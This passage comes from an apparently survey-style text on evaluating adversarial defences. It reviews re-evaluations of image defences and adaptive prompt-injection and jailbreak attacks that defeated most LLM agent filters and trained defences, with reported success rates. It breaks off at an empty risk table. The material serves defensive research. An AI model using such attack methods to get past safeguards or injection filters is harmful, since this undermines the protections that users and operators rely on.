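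Next, the attacker checks that the search has converged, meaning that more effort no longer lowers the defence's accuracy. The designers of the Ensemble Diversity defence had run several similar attacks for only ten small steps each, and reported 48% accuracy. Tramèr and colleagues tripled the step size, which reduced accuracy to 26%. Running 250 steps reduced it to 10%, and repeating the attack three times on each image reduced it to 7%. A different attack on the images still classified correctly reduced it to zero.

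If the attack still fails, the attacker uses what they learned to form a new idea about the defence and tries again. Tramèr and colleagues advise starting with plain gradient descent and adding complications only when it fails, because each one is another chance to make a mistake.

### Two re-evaluations of image defences

In 2018, Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences whose designers claimed white-box robustness without a proof, all from ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven relied on what they call obfuscated gradients, which are missing, misleading or unstable. An attack that follows such gradients can't make progress, but the adversarial examples still exist, and an attacker may still find them another way.

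Gradients can become useless in several ways. An operation such as rounding has no helpful gradient. Random choices inside the defence change the gradient each time. A very long chain of calculations can shrink the gradient almost to nothing or make it enormous. Athalye and colleagues got round these problems by replacing the operation with a smooth approximation, averaging over the random choices, or rewriting the calculation. They broke six of the seven defences completely and the other partly.

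The original evaluations had failed for ordinary reasons. The designers of one randomised defence had tested it with a single gradient step, computed for one random choice. The designers of PixelDefend had dismissed an attack on the whole system as too difficult to compute. They claimed 46% accuracy, which Athalye and colleagues reduced to 9%. The two defences that didn't obfuscate gradients both used adversarial training, in which the model learns from attacks generated during training. Athalye and colleagues could not reduce the claimed robustness of either.

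Defenders responded by testing more carefully. According to Tramèr and colleagues, the share of defences with an adaptive evaluation rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Yet their attacks still reduced robustness below the claimed level for all thirteen defences they studied. The table shows five of these defences, but the limits on the attacker differ, so the results can't be used to rank them.

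| Defence | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | What was wrong with the original attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-Winners Take All | 50% | 0.16% | It followed gradients that jump about |
| Ensemble Diversity | 48% | 0% | It stopped too early |
| Error Correcting Codes | 57% | 5% | Nobody had adapted it |
| Asymmetrical Adversarial Training | 30% | 11% | It tried to fool every detector |
| Mixup Inference | 57% | 43.9% | It averaged the results of non-adaptive attacks |

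Tramèr and colleagues picked the thirteen defences to illustrate different ideas, so their success against all of them isn't an estimate of how many published defences would fail. They did choose the defences before they knew the results, and the designers of twelve confirmed that the attacks worked. "Nearly all" is also a generous count of the defences with adaptive evaluations, since their own summaries describe three of the thirteen as lacking an explicit one.

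Some defences kept part of their robustness. Mixup Inference ended at 43.9% accuracy, but the same model without it scored 42.5%, so the defence contributed almost nothing. ME-Net still had 15% accuracy after the best attack, which suggests it did some good.

### The Attacker Moves Second

Researchers who turned to language models largely went back to testing defences with static attack sets and unmodified standard attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked twelve defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections to see what such evaluations had missed. Most of the defences' designers had reported attack success rates near zero.

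All their attacks repeat the same loop: propose an input, score the result, keep the promising inputs and use them to propose better ones. They used four versions of it:

- Gradient-based attacks choose replacement words by following gradients. Nasr and colleagues consider these unreliable for text and used them on only one defence.
- Reinforcement learning trains an attacking model on its own successes and failures. It ran 32 sessions for each case, with five attempts in a session.
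- Search keeps a pool of injections and has a language model rewrite them, with up to 800 queries per case. A second model scores each attempt from 1 to 10, because a bare yes or no would give the search no direction.
- Human attackers took part in an online contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

Seven of the defences can be added to any agent, and the search attack was tested against them on 80 cases from AgentDojo. Spotlighting marks untrusted text so that the model can tell it from instructions, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after that text. Protect AI, PIGuard, PromptGuard and Model Armor are filters, and MELON compares two runs of the agent. The table gives attack success rates for two underlying models. Its last column is the share of ordinary AgentDojo tasks that the agent completed with each defence in place.

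| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, static | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, static | GPT-5 Mini, search | Tasks completed, Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% | 73% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% | 39% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% | 72% |
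| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% | 59% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% | 58% |

The static attack is a poor test, most clearly on GPT-5 Mini. It never succeeded against that model, even with no defence, so a team using only this attack could have credited any of the seven defences with perfect protection.

The other five defences did no better. RPO adds a protective prompt optimised against known jailbreaks, and a reinforcement-learning attack beat it 98% of the time. Circuit Breakers and StruQ train the model on examples of attacks, and both failed in every case tested. Attack success against MetaSecAlign, which uses similar training, rose from a reported 2% to 96%. Data Sentinel checks whether incoming text stops a model from repeating a secret word. The attackers got past this check and made the protected model do their task instead of the user's with over 80% accuracy, about the same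 as on an undefended model.

The attack on MELON also gives a rough measure of how much it helps to know the defence. With Llama 3.3 70B as the agent, the search succeeded 76% of the time with no description of MELON and 95% with full details, so feedback alone was enough for most of the successes.

With GPT-5 Mini, Spotlighting lowered the search's success rate from 75% to 47%, so Nasr and colleagues slightly overstate their case when they conclude that defences which only change the prompt offer no improvement over an undefended model. They expect that a bigger search budget would remove this protection, but they didn't test this. The search also ran only once per case, and its results vary a lot between runs.

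The twelve also leave out an important kind of defence, systems such as CaMeL that plan an agent's actions before it reads untrusted text. Nasr and colleagues skipped these systems because injections would be bound to fail in most of their cases. Their results are therefore no evidence against planning first, though they note that these systems handle only some tasks.

### How the human attackers compared

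Nasr and colleagues could compare people with the search on 29 scenarios. At least one contestant succeeded in every scenario, while the search succeeded in 69%. The comparison favours the people, because up to several hundred of them tried each scenario and the search had one run. Three contestants attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search.

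The contestants didn't know which defences, if any, were in place. They adapted by watching the agent's actions and revising their text.

Success rates per submission are harder to interpret. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, 9.3% of submissions succeeded without PromptGuard and 23.8% with it. A filter is unlikely to have helped the attackers, so the difference probably reflects who took part and which attacks they submitted. Some rates appear as 0.0%, including those for GPT-5 with and without Protect AI. If contestants beat every challenge, as Nasr and colleagues say, these rates must have been rounded down from a few successes.

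### Adaptive tests of agent defences in 2026

In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) tested ten agent defences with an attacker that uses far fewer resources. A language model uses the record of which injections have worked to predict what kind of defence is active and write a new injection. It does this six times for each target and receives only each injection's success rate as feedback. Its injections must also work across several user requests, since a real attacker rarely knows what the user will ask.

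Even this modest attacker got past some filters more often than the static attack did. With GPT-4o mini as the agent, its success rate against PIGuard was 28%, compared with zero for the static attack. Against DataFilter, it was 33.4%, compared with 12.6%.

Defences that restrict what an agent may do held up better. Adapting the attack raised its success rate against DRIFT only from 2.6% to 6.4%, and did not raise it against Progent. Ma and colleagues argue that rewording alone cannot get an attack past CaMeL or ROPE if their policies are correct, because both track where information came from. Four of AutoDojo's authors also designed ROPE, so an outside test of ROPE would be welcome. These restrictions can also stop an agent from completing ordinary tasks. With DRIFT, Claude Haiku 4.5 completed 45.6% of them, down from 70.2%.

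The two sets of tests gave very different results for PIGuard. AutoDojo succeeded 4.6% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Flash, while the search by Nasr and colleagues succeeded 71% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models and tasks differed, but so did the attackers. The search could make up to 800 queries per case and had access to the filter's confidence score. Readers can learn little about how hard a team tried from the word "adaptive" alone, since both attacks are adaptive.

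Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, made the attacker stronger by having teams of AI agents search for injections in parallel, share notes and see one another's best attempts. An injection earns partial credit if it makes the target use the right tool with the wrong details, which gives the search a measure of progress. The attacker's goals are mostly harmless actions unrelated to the user's request, so the test measures a model's ability to ignore injected instructions separately from its ability to recognise a dangerous action.

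Every model tested became much less resistant as the attacker grew more capable. The targets included four versions of Gemini, with the protections outside the model switched off, so the results don't measure the security of Google's products.

Kurakin and colleagues also suggest that human attackers may be finding fewer attacks that work, because recent Gemini models and some Claude models fail against fewer than 1% of the attacks from a public contest. But these are transferred attacks, which people wrote against other models. The low rate shows that a static set of attacks has become outdated, but skilled people might still succeed if they worked on the new models directly.

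### The argument for depth

One reason to test a few attack classes hard is that attackers usually respond to a finished defence. They can do this even when a company hides its defence, as long as they can make repeated attempts and see the results. The attack on MELON succeeded 76% of the time even though the attacker was not told about the defence.

A weak attack's failure is poor evidence that a defence is robust, because the attack would probably have failed against a fragile defence too. Suppose a reader gives a new defence a 20% chance of being robust, and a weak attack fails against all robust defences and 90% of fragile ones. Its failure against the new defence raises the reader's estimate only to 22%. If a strong attack fails against all robust defences but only 20% of fragile ones, its failure would raise the estimate from 20% to 56%.

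Even if ten weak attacks fail independently, the estimate rises only to 42%, which is still below the figure for one strong attack. The failures are also unlikely to be independent. A defence that obfuscates gradients can stop every standard attack that relies on gradients, so the tenth failure may add almost no evidence beyond the first.

These premises imply that testing a few classes hard gives better evidence about those classes than light tests do, but not that the untested classes are safe. The argument also applies only to failed attacks. A successful attack shows that the defence has a weakness, however little effort the attack took, so briefly trying an attack from a neglected class can be well worth doing.

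The search by Nasr and colleagues usually levelled off after 100 to 200 of its 800 queries. Once a search has levelled off, a team will probably learn more from changing the objective, starting afresh or trying another attack class than from running another 600 queries of the same kind.

### Objections to relying on adaptive attacks

Adaptive attacks are hard to standardise. Ma and colleagues complain that attacks developed with human help are neither reproducible nor scalable, and Nasr and colleagues warn against using their own figures to compare defences. A shared automatic attack would make comparison easier, but Tramèr and colleagues point out that for any given attack, somebody can build a fragile defence that stops it. They completely broke two defences that AutoAttack, an automated tool, had only partly broken.

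Ma and colleagues offer a reasonable compromise by fixing the procedure and letting it produce different attacks for each defence, so other teams can repeat the test under the same conditions. The result still describes one attacker with a small budget, as the figures for PIGuard show.

The results also depend on the attacker's skill. The designers of a defence know it best, but they also have the most to lose by breaking it. Carlini and colleagues urge them to try to prove the defence ineffective once it is finished. They also ask designers to release code and trained models so that others can try, but in 2019 they estimated that only one paper re-evaluated old defences for every ten that proposed new ones. Outside testing is even harder for language models because most developers of adaptive attacks keep their code or attacking models private for fear of misuse. Kurakin and colleagues found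 only one open attacker that they could reproduce, and it rarely succeeded even against older models.

Finally, there is no natural point at which to stop. The attack that cut Ensemble Diversity's survival rate from 7% to zero didn't exist when the defence was published, so its designers couldn't have tested against it. This is a good reason to treat every survival rate as provisional, but it doesn't justify stopping early, since most of the defence's apparent robustness disappeared when Tramèr and colleagues ran a familiar attack for longer with bigger steps.

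### Signs that an attack was too weak

Researchers can often show that a stronger attack exists, even though they can't prove that they have found the strongest one. Athalye et al. and Carlini et al. recommend looking for results that would be impossible, or at least very surprising, if the attack were working properly.

| Result | Why it is suspicious |
|---|---|
| Doubling the number of steps raises the success rate | The search hadn't finished |
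| A one-step attack beats a many-step attack | The longer search has probably got stuck |
| A gradient-free attack beats a gradient-based one | The gradients are probably misleading |
| Random changes succeed where the attack failed | A guided search should find such easy failures |
| A larger ε doesn't raise the success rate | The attacker can still use every smaller change |
| With no limit on the change, some attacks fail | The attacker could replace the whole image |
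| The attack fails even with the defence's random choices fixed | Something other than the randomness is stopping it |

Some designers' own results contained evidence that their attacks were too weak. The defence thermometer encoding, combined with adversarial training, had 80% accuracy against its designers' white-box attack but 67% against adversarial examples made for a different model, which a white-box attacker could also have used. Athalye and colleagues later reduced its accuracy to 30%, which is lower than adversarial training achieves alone.

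The designers of a detector for altered speech recordings tried three adaptive attacks. One of them often failed even with no limit on how much it could change the recording, so Tramèr and colleagues concluded that the attack must contain an error. After they corrected several details, it succeeded every time with small changes to the recordings.

These checks can miss problems. Carlini and colleagues call their checklist neither necessary nor sufficient, and expect some useless defences to pass all of it. Convergence, for instance, shows only that more iterations of one method with one objective won't improve the attack. A team that trained its defence on a particular attack should also test it with others, since the model may have learned to resist only that attack.

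Text has no ε, so some of the checks have no direct equivalent for language models. A team can still double the number of attempts, restart the search from different injections, and compare the adaptive attack with a static one. AutoDojo sometimes did worse than the static attack against weak defences because it had to return an injection that differed from its starting examples. When this happens, the team should count a case as broken if either attack succeeded.

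A study should also confirm that a new attack can work. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (LaunchSafe Research, 2026) tests Progent under three conditions: a standard attack with no defence, the same attack with Progent, and an adaptive attack with Progent. The adaptive attack targets the language model that writes Progent's rules, the only part of the defence that isn't deterministic. Progent's designers had reported success rates of roughly 0.5% to 4.2% for their own attacks on this part.

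The three conditions separate the effect of the defence from the effect of adapting the attack. But if an adaptive attack fails, the team can't tell from them alone whether Progent stopped it or the attack was badly made. Carlini and colleagues recommend trying any new attack on a system that researchers have deliberately made insecure. For Progent, that could be a version whose rule-writing model accepts whatever it reads. If the attack can't beat that version, its failure against the real one isn't evidence that Progent works.

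## When one attack class can stand in for another

Adapting an attack to a defence takes a lot of work, so a team will want to skip any class whose result it can predict from the others. Sometimes it can infer the result logically, because a stronger attacker can do everything a weaker one can. More often, researchers rely on having seen a defence against one class hold up against another. Either reason can mislead a team that doesn't check whether it applies to its own defence.

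### When one class contains another

Suppose every altered input that a weaker attacker may submit is also open to a stronger attacker. Then, for any defence,

survival against the best stronger attack ≤ survival against the best weaker attack.

The same reasoning applies to knowledge and resources. A white-box attacker can run any black-box attack, and an attacker with 1,000 queries can stop after 100.

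A white-box result can stand in for a black-box one only when the defence does well. If survival against the best white-box attack is 90%, survival against black-box attacks is at least 90%. If white-box survival is 5%, black-box survival could be anything from 5% to 100%, so a company that faces only black-box attackers still has to measure it.

Attack classes that look nested often only overlap. The ℓ∞ size of a change is never larger than its ℓ2 size, so an ℓ∞ limit of 0.3 permits every change with an ℓ2 size of up to 0.3. But researchers usually set the ℓ2 limit much higher. In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) used an ℓ∞ limit of 0.3 and an ℓ2 limit of 2 on MNIST, whose images have 784 pixels. Changing every pixel by 0.3 stays within the ℓ∞ limit but gives an ℓ2 size of 8.4. Turning one black pixel white gives a size of 1 under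 both norms, which breaks only the ℓ∞ limit. Neither class contains the other, so the team can't drop one on the grounds that the other covers it.

Occasionally two classes can stand in for several others. Dai, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *Position Paper*, cite a proof by Croce and Hein that a model robust to both ℓ1 and ℓ∞ changes is also robust to changes under the other ℓp norms, up to a size that depends on the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ limits.

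### Why the order can fail in practice

Dai and colleagues distinguish the ideal attack, which finds the most damaging permitted input, from the procedure an attacker uses to search for that input. The inequality applies to ideal attacks, but researchers can only run search procedures.

Suppose a defence's true survival rate is 40% against white-box attackers and 60% against black-box ones. A team runs a white-box attack that gets stuck, measures 75% survival, and concludes that black-box survival must be at least 75%. The inference is valid, but it relies on a white-box figure that is too high, and by skipping the black-box attack, the team loses its best chance of noticing the error.

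Tramèr and Boneh trained an MNIST model to resist ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.3, and it learned to ignore pixel values below roughly that level. Most pixels in an MNIST image are black, with a value of zero, so an ℓ∞ attacker can't raise them far enough to affect the model. An attacker with an ℓ2 limit of 2 can raise a few pixels well above 0.3 and fool the model. But a tiny increase in a black pixel has no effect, so the gradient there is zero and doesn't show that a larger increase would work.

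The model therefore looked robust to gradient-based ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks, but attacks that used only its answers broke it. Training on all three kinds of change again produced a model that hid its gradients, and its accuracy was only 52% once Tramèr and Boneh added gradient-free attacks. A white-box attacker could have run those attacks too, so the best white-box attacks were still at least as strong as the best black-box ones. But the gradient-based attacks that most teams would have used were weaker.

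### Transfer between kinds of image change

When neither class contains the other, a team has to rely on evidence that robustness transfers. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) looked for such evidence in *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, using 100 categories of ImageNet and five kinds of change: ℓ∞, ℓ2, ℓ1, elastic distortion (which bends the image) and changes to the numbers that JPEG compression uses to store the image. They trained models against each kind at several strengths, then tested the models with 32 attacks covering all five kinds.

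Robustness to elastic distortion transferred poorly. Training against strong elastic distortions generally raised accuracy against other strong ones but lowered it against every other kind of attack. Robustness from ℓ2 training transferred better. The ℓ2-trained models were slightly less accurate than ℓ∞-trained models against ℓ∞ attacks but more accurate against the other four kinds.

Kang and colleagues warn that a poor choice of attack strengths can distort such comparisons. If a team tests a defence against strong ℓ∞ attacks and weak elastic ones, robustness will seem to transfer even if it doesn't. They recommend a range of strengths for each class, starting where training against the attack barely reduces ordinary accuracy and ending where the attack either greatly reduces the accuracy of even a model trained against it or starts to confuse people. They also weren't confident that their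 elastic attack had found the worst distortions, so the true transfer to that class may be lower than they measured.

Tramèr and Boneh proved that in some settings robustness to one attack class rules out robustness to another. Suppose each example has a label of +1 or −1, one strong clue and 10,000 weak ones. The strong clue equals the label 95% of the time. Each weak clue is a random number with a standard deviation of 1 and an average of 0.02 times the label. A single weak clue barely helps predict the label, but the sum of all 10,000 has the same sign as the label about 98% of the time.

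An ℓ∞ attacker with a limit of 0.04 can't flip the strong clue but can move the average of every weak clue from 0.02 to −0.02. An ℓ1 attacker with a total limit of 2 can flip the strong clue between +1 and −1 but hardly affects the sum of the weak ones. In both a positive example after the ℓ∞ attack and a negative example after the ℓ1 attack, the strong clue usually points to +1 and the weak clues point to −1. These two kinds of example have exactly the same distribution but opposite labels, so no classifier can tell them apart. Averaged over the two attacks, every classifier is wrong at least half the time.

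Real images are less extreme than this simple setting, which Tramèr and Boneh say does not necessarily show what is unavoidable in practice. But they also measured a conflict, though a milder one, on CIFAR-10. The table gives accuracy under attack. In the last two columns, the attacker picks the more damaging attack class for each image.

| Attacks used in training | ℓ∞ only | ℓ∞ or ℓ1 | ℓ∞ or rotation and shift |
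|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ℓ∞ | 71.0% | 16.4% | 8.7% |
| ℓ1 | 53.4% | 53.1% | Not reported |
| Rotation and shift | 0.0% | Not reported | 0.0% |
| Both classes named in the column | Not applicable | 61.1% | 65.7% |

A team that trained and tested only on ℓ∞ changes would have reported 71% accuracy for a model that an attacker with a slightly wider choice of changes could fool on most images. A team also can't assume that transfer from one class to another works in reverse. The ℓ1-trained model kept 53.4% accuracy against ℓ∞ attacks, but the ℓ∞-trained model did badly against an attacker who could also use ℓ1.

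Even a study that tests both classes may miss attacks that combine them. Tramèr and Boneh let an attacker split the allowance between two classes, for example by applying a half-sized rotation and then half-sized ℓ∞ noise. On CIFAR-10, this cut the accuracy of the model trained on both from 65.7% to 56.0%. Mixing ℓ∞ and ℓ1 changes cut accuracy less, from 61.1% to 58.0%. They had predicted this difference. For a linear classifier, the damage from a mixture of two ℓp changes is a weighted average of the damage from each at full strength, so it can't exceed the larger of the two. This argument doesn't apply to rotation, which moves pixels around instead of adding to them.

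### Later results for images

*MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023) compared 16 defended models on nine types of attack at 20 strengths each. Because some attacks are harder than others for any model, the benchmark divides a defence's accuracy against each attack by the accuracy of the best model for that attack, and multiplies by 100. For example, if the best models score 70% against ℓ2 changes and 50% against spatial ones, a defence that scores 63% and 5% gets ratios of 90 and 10, with an average of 50 and a worst case of 10.

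The defences had made progress on average, but in the worst case all of them were less accurate than random guessing. That is a harsh standard, since the worst of 180 attacks is likely to be very strong. Even so, an average is poor evidence for dropping a class, because a defence can transfer well to eight types of attack, fail completely on the ninth, and still have a good average.

Some later defences were designed to resist attacks they were not trained on. According to the position paper by Dai and colleagues, Laidlaw et al. trained models on changes limited by an estimate of what people notice, instead of by an ℓp norm, and the models also resisted ℓp, spatial and colour changes. Other researchers have improved robustness to unfamiliar attacks by penalising models whose internal or final outputs change too much when the input changes slightly. This can lower accuracy on unaltered images.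 One such defence scored 69.95% on CIFAR-10, compared with 95.7% for Tramèr and Boneh's undefended model.

### Transfer between attacks on language models

Damianakis and Psounis's example of training that backfired comes from *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), in which He, Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on standard injections and on others that an attacking model wrote, mostly from two templates. After training, the success rate of InjecAgent, a family of attacks absent from the training data, rose from 25.7% to 30.7%.

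Robustness did fail to transfer here, but it transferred elsewhere in the same experiment. The average success rate of unfamiliar static attacks fell from 33.3% to 19.6%, and that of an adaptive search fell from 57.5% to 40.0%. Robustness therefore transferred on average, although one family of attacks became more effective. These averages contradict the conclusion of He et al. that the training failed to improve robustness to unfamiliar strategies.

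The cause of the increase is also unclear. The earlier figures seem to come from the model before any of this training, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the two repetitive templates from the effect of the standard injections. The trained model also completed fewer ordinary tasks (49.5% compared with 61.9%), which suggests the training changed more than its response to attacks.

Damianakis and Psounis cite better evidence that variety helps. In Dabas et al.'s study of jailbreaks, models became more robust to unfamiliar attacks as their training covered more skills, meaning reusable methods of attack, while the amount of training data stayed the same. This matters because more varied collections are often larger, and the extra examples could otherwise explain the improvement.

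He and colleagues also tested the effect of variety by rewarding the attacking model for strategies unlike those in its earlier attacks. For each of five periods, they trained a new defender on that period's attacks and tested it against ChatInject, another unfamiliar attack. With the reward, ChatInject's success rate fell from 50% in the first period to 20% in the last, while without it the rate rose from 20% to 25%. The trends favour the reward, but the two runs ended only five percentage points apart, and much of the improvement came from the rewarded run's unusually high starting rate.

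Changing what the model learned had a larger effect. He et al. trained another copy to reason about whether each planned action followed from the user's request. The average success rate of unfamiliar static attacks fell to 4.19%, though the adaptive search still succeeded 27.5% of the time. An attacker can reword an injection but can't alter the user's request, so there is more reason to expect a defence to transfer if it relies on the request than if it recognises suspicious phrases.

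A defence's success against unfamiliar static attacks is weak evidence that it will withstand adaptive ones. SecAlign's developers trained it on two simple kinds of injection and reported that it withstood stronger, unfamiliar attacks, but its successor, MetaSecAlign, failed against Nasr and colleagues' adaptive attacks. Similarly, *Steering Beyond the Support* reports that defences that adjust a model's internal activity to make it refuse jailbreaks often fail on attacks outside their fixed training sets.

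### Should researchers study one class at a time?

Dai and colleagues use such results to argue against the field's concentration on single attack types. They consider it unrealistic to assume that an attacker will use only the kind of change the defender prepared for, since an attacker who has read the literature can choose from many. In one of their examples, a model trained against ℓ2 changes of up to 0.5 had 66.65% accuracy against those changes and 0.76% against a spatial attack. They want researchers to train against several classes at once and to test defences on classes the designers didn't consider.

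They also propose a third problem, continual adaptive robustness, in which defenders update a model as new attacks appear. The defender and attacker each have a growing list of known attack classes. If both learn of a new class on day t and retraining takes ten days, the model is exposed to it until day t + 10. A weaker defence that takes one day to update may therefore protect users better than a stronger one that takes a month. The update must also preserve robustness to the old attacks.

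This would reduce the harm from leaving a class out, but only if the defender finds out about the attack. Attackers and defenders can both start work once a research group publishes an attack, but a system may stay exposed indefinitely to one that an attacker discovers privately. Dai and colleagues knew of no existing work that directly addressed the problem, so a team in 2024 couldn't count on a proven method for adding missing classes later.

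It is reasonable for researchers to solve a narrow problem with clear rules first, because they can then compare methods and tell whether they are improving. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) took this approach. Its leaderboard, which evaluated more than 120 models, began with ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks and common kinds of image damage, and left other tasks for possible later extensions.

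Covering more attack classes also takes more computing power. MultiRobustBench needs 180 evaluations for each model, 60 of them with the slow but reliable AutoAttack, so it uses only the small images of CIFAR-10 and networks much smaller than the best on RobustBench. A team with the same computing power could have tested fewer classes on the strongest available models.

Tractability is a convincing reason to start with ℓ∞ attacks. It would also be a reason to skip other attack classes if solutions for ℓ∞ attacks carried over to them. Goodfellow had hoped they would, but by 2018 they hadn't. A researcher who studies ℓ∞ attacks because they are tractable can learn a great deal about them, but should claim robustness only to them.

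### Guarantees that settle a whole class

A certificate lets a team drop attacks without relying on transfer. The proof for an image covers every attack within the stated limit, including ones nobody has invented, so the team gains nothing by attacking that image within the limit.

Certificates usually cover only some of the images. Suppose a team certifies 60 of 100 images and then attacks the other 40, fooling the model on 25. Robust accuracy is between 60% and 75%, because the remaining 15 images are neither certified nor successfully attacked. The team can limit further attacks from that class to those 15.

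A certificate guarantees nothing about changes outside its limit. For a CIFAR-10 image, an ℓ2 certificate of 0.5 also covers ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.5/√3072, or about 2.3/255. It doesn't cover the common ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, which allows changes with an ℓ2 size of up to 1.74. It also doesn't cover a rotation unless the resulting change in pixel values is small enough. Dai and colleagues note that researchers derive certificates from the mathematical properties of a particular attack class. There are separate certified methods for patches and for geometric changes, but in 2024 they knew of only one method that certified against several ℓp norms together.

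Some agent designs offer a similar guarantee. CaMeL plans the agent's actions before the agent reads any untrusted text, so that text can't add a step to the plan. Damianakis and Psounis argue that rewording an injection can't test such a system, because its design resists injected text. If the design works as intended, a team can drop all six of Damianakis and Psounis's wording classes when testing attacks that aim to add a forbidden action.

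The guarantee doesn't cover goals the attacker can reach within the plan. Suppose a user asks an agent to pay the invoice in an email. The plan already includes a payment, so an attacker can redirect it by changing the account number on the invoice, without adding a step. Stopping this requires another rule, such as a list of approved recipients. He and colleagues left planning defences out of their comparison because a fair test needs tasks in which both security and usefulness depend on untrusted text. A defence can look perfect on tasks where the agent never has to act on what it reads.

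A design guarantee also depends on correct code and correct rules, which a mathematical proof about the design doesn't establish. Some of the injections that Damianakis and Psounis replayed against Progent, DRIFT and ROPE succeeded without adaptation. These systems use different methods from CaMeL, so the successes don't refute its guarantee, but they are a good reason to try a few attacks on any system that is supposed to be safe by design. The three defences also lowered the agent's completion rate on ordinary tasks by 18 to 32 percentage points, so a team should check that a system blocks attacks for the intended reason and not because it has stopped doing much.

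### Testing the expected order

A team can test its reason for dropping a class with a small experiment:

1. Before running anything, write down the expected result, such as "black-box attacks won't break any case that withstands the white-box attack".
2. Run the attack that is supposed to stand in for the other class, and choose about 30 cases at random from those that withstand it.
3. Attack these cases with the class to be dropped, using an attack that works on an undefended system and that someone has adapted to the defence.
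4. Give the stand-in attack the same number of extra attempts on the same 30 cases.

The team should judge a stand-in attack by the cases that withstood it, because overall success rates can hide cases that the stand-in misses and the other attack breaks. If white-box attacks break 60% of cases and black-box attacks break 30%, white-box attacks may look like a safe stand-in, but some of the 30% may be cases that the white-box attacks missed.

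The fourth step controls for effort, because a language model may fail on the next attempt by chance, whichever kind of attack the team uses. If the stand-in attack, given its extra attempts, breaks as many of the 30 cases as the other class does, the team probably stopped too early. If only the other class breaks them, it exposes failures that the stand-in misses.

The team's next step depends on why it expected one attack class to stand in for the other. If a black-box attack breaks a case that withstood a white-box attack, the team has found a hardness inversion. It should count the case as broken for both attackers and repair the white-box attack before trusting its other results. If the team had instead assumed that robustness to ℓ∞ changes would transfer to rotations, for example, a successful rotation attack shows that robustness didn't transfer on that case, and rotations belong in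 the full study.

If none of the 30 attacks succeeds, the class probably doesn't break many of the remaining cases. If it could break 10% of them, at least one of the 30 attacks would succeed about 96% of the time. At 2%, that chance falls to 45%, so the team may still miss a rare weakness that a determined attacker would find.

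## Ranking attack classes by likelihood and harm

A team that has set aside the classes it can predict from others may still have more than it can test. It can rank the remaining classes by risk and study those at the top. A common measure of risk is the expected harm:

risk = chance that someone tries the attack × chance that it succeeds if tried × harm if it succeeds

Suppose a shop uses a model to filter out scam messages. In a given year there is a 90% chance that scammers will reword their messages to get past it, a 20% chance that this works, and a loss of $10,000 if it does. The risk is $1,800. Someone might also corrupt the filter's training data. If the chance of an attempt is 1%, the chance of success is 50% and the loss would be $1 million, the risk is $5,000, so the rarer attack ranks first. But few teams could tell a 1% chance of an attempt from a 0.1% chance, and at 0.1% the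 risk is only $500, which reverses the order.

### FRAME, step by step

*FRAME* (Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai, 2025) proposes a largely automated ranking for system owners who know their system well but not the research on attacks. The owner picks one kind of attacker, such as a customer or an employee, and answers 33 questions. Eleven are about how much harm various failures would do, 18 are about conditions that help or hinder the attacker, such as access to the training data, and four are about the system itself. The method converts the answers about harm and conditions into scores between 0 and 1.

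A prepared table lists the conditions that matter for each attack and the harms it can cause. The feasibility of an attack is the product of its condition scores:

feasibility = c₁ × c₂ × … × cₙ

An attack's feasibility is the product of its condition scores, so the attack is impossible if any condition scores zero. An attack with five conditions that each score 0.5 has a feasibility of about 0.03, so attacks with few requirements tend to rank higher. Feasibility also depends on how finely the table divides the conditions, because splitting one condition into two usually lowers the product.

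Shapira and colleagues calculate feasibility separately for digital attacks, such as sending a file, and physical ones, such as placing an object in front of a camera. They take logarithms and rescale the results so that the least feasible attack on the list gets 0 and the most feasible gets 1. The least feasible attack therefore always gets a risk score of zero by that route, however much harm it could do. Adding an attack to the list can change the others' scores.

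The next input is a success rate, which comes from a collection of published attacks. The program looks for results that match both the attack and the system. If it finds none, it relaxes the criteria in stages and gives closer matches more weight. For example, if close matches average 60% with a weight of 3 and looser ones average 20% with a weight of 1, the estimate is 50%. The program then calculates a likelihood for each route and combines the two:

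likelihood = rescaled feasibility × success rate

overall likelihood = 1 − (1 − digital likelihood) × (1 − physical likelihood)

Shapira and colleagues describe a harm score that rises with the number of harms and their severity. The formula in their paper seems to run the wrong way, since it multiplies together 1 − s for each harm of severity s, and this product falls as severity rises. One minus the product fits their description. With this correction, an attack that causes two harms of severity 0.6 and 0.5 has a harm score of 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. The final score is

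risk = 10 × overall likelihood × harm score,

with a maximum of 10.

The method automatically gives some attacks a score of zero. If the system returns only decisions, for example, it drops attacks that need confidence scores. It also drops white-box attacks unless the attacker has complete knowledge of the model or full access to its workings. These rules suit an owner worried about a particular attacker, but they would remove the white-box tests that Carlini and colleagues want for a general claim of robustness.

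### A small ranking

Suppose a company trains a language model partly on public web pages and sells access to it. The attacker can publish web pages and query the model, but can't see its parameters and has no physical route of attack. Feasibility on the company's full list of attacks ranges from 0.0001 to 1, so the rescaled feasibility is 1 + log₁₀(feasibility) / 4.

| Attack class | Feasibility | Rescaled | Success rate | Harm | Risk |
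|---|---|---|---|---|---|
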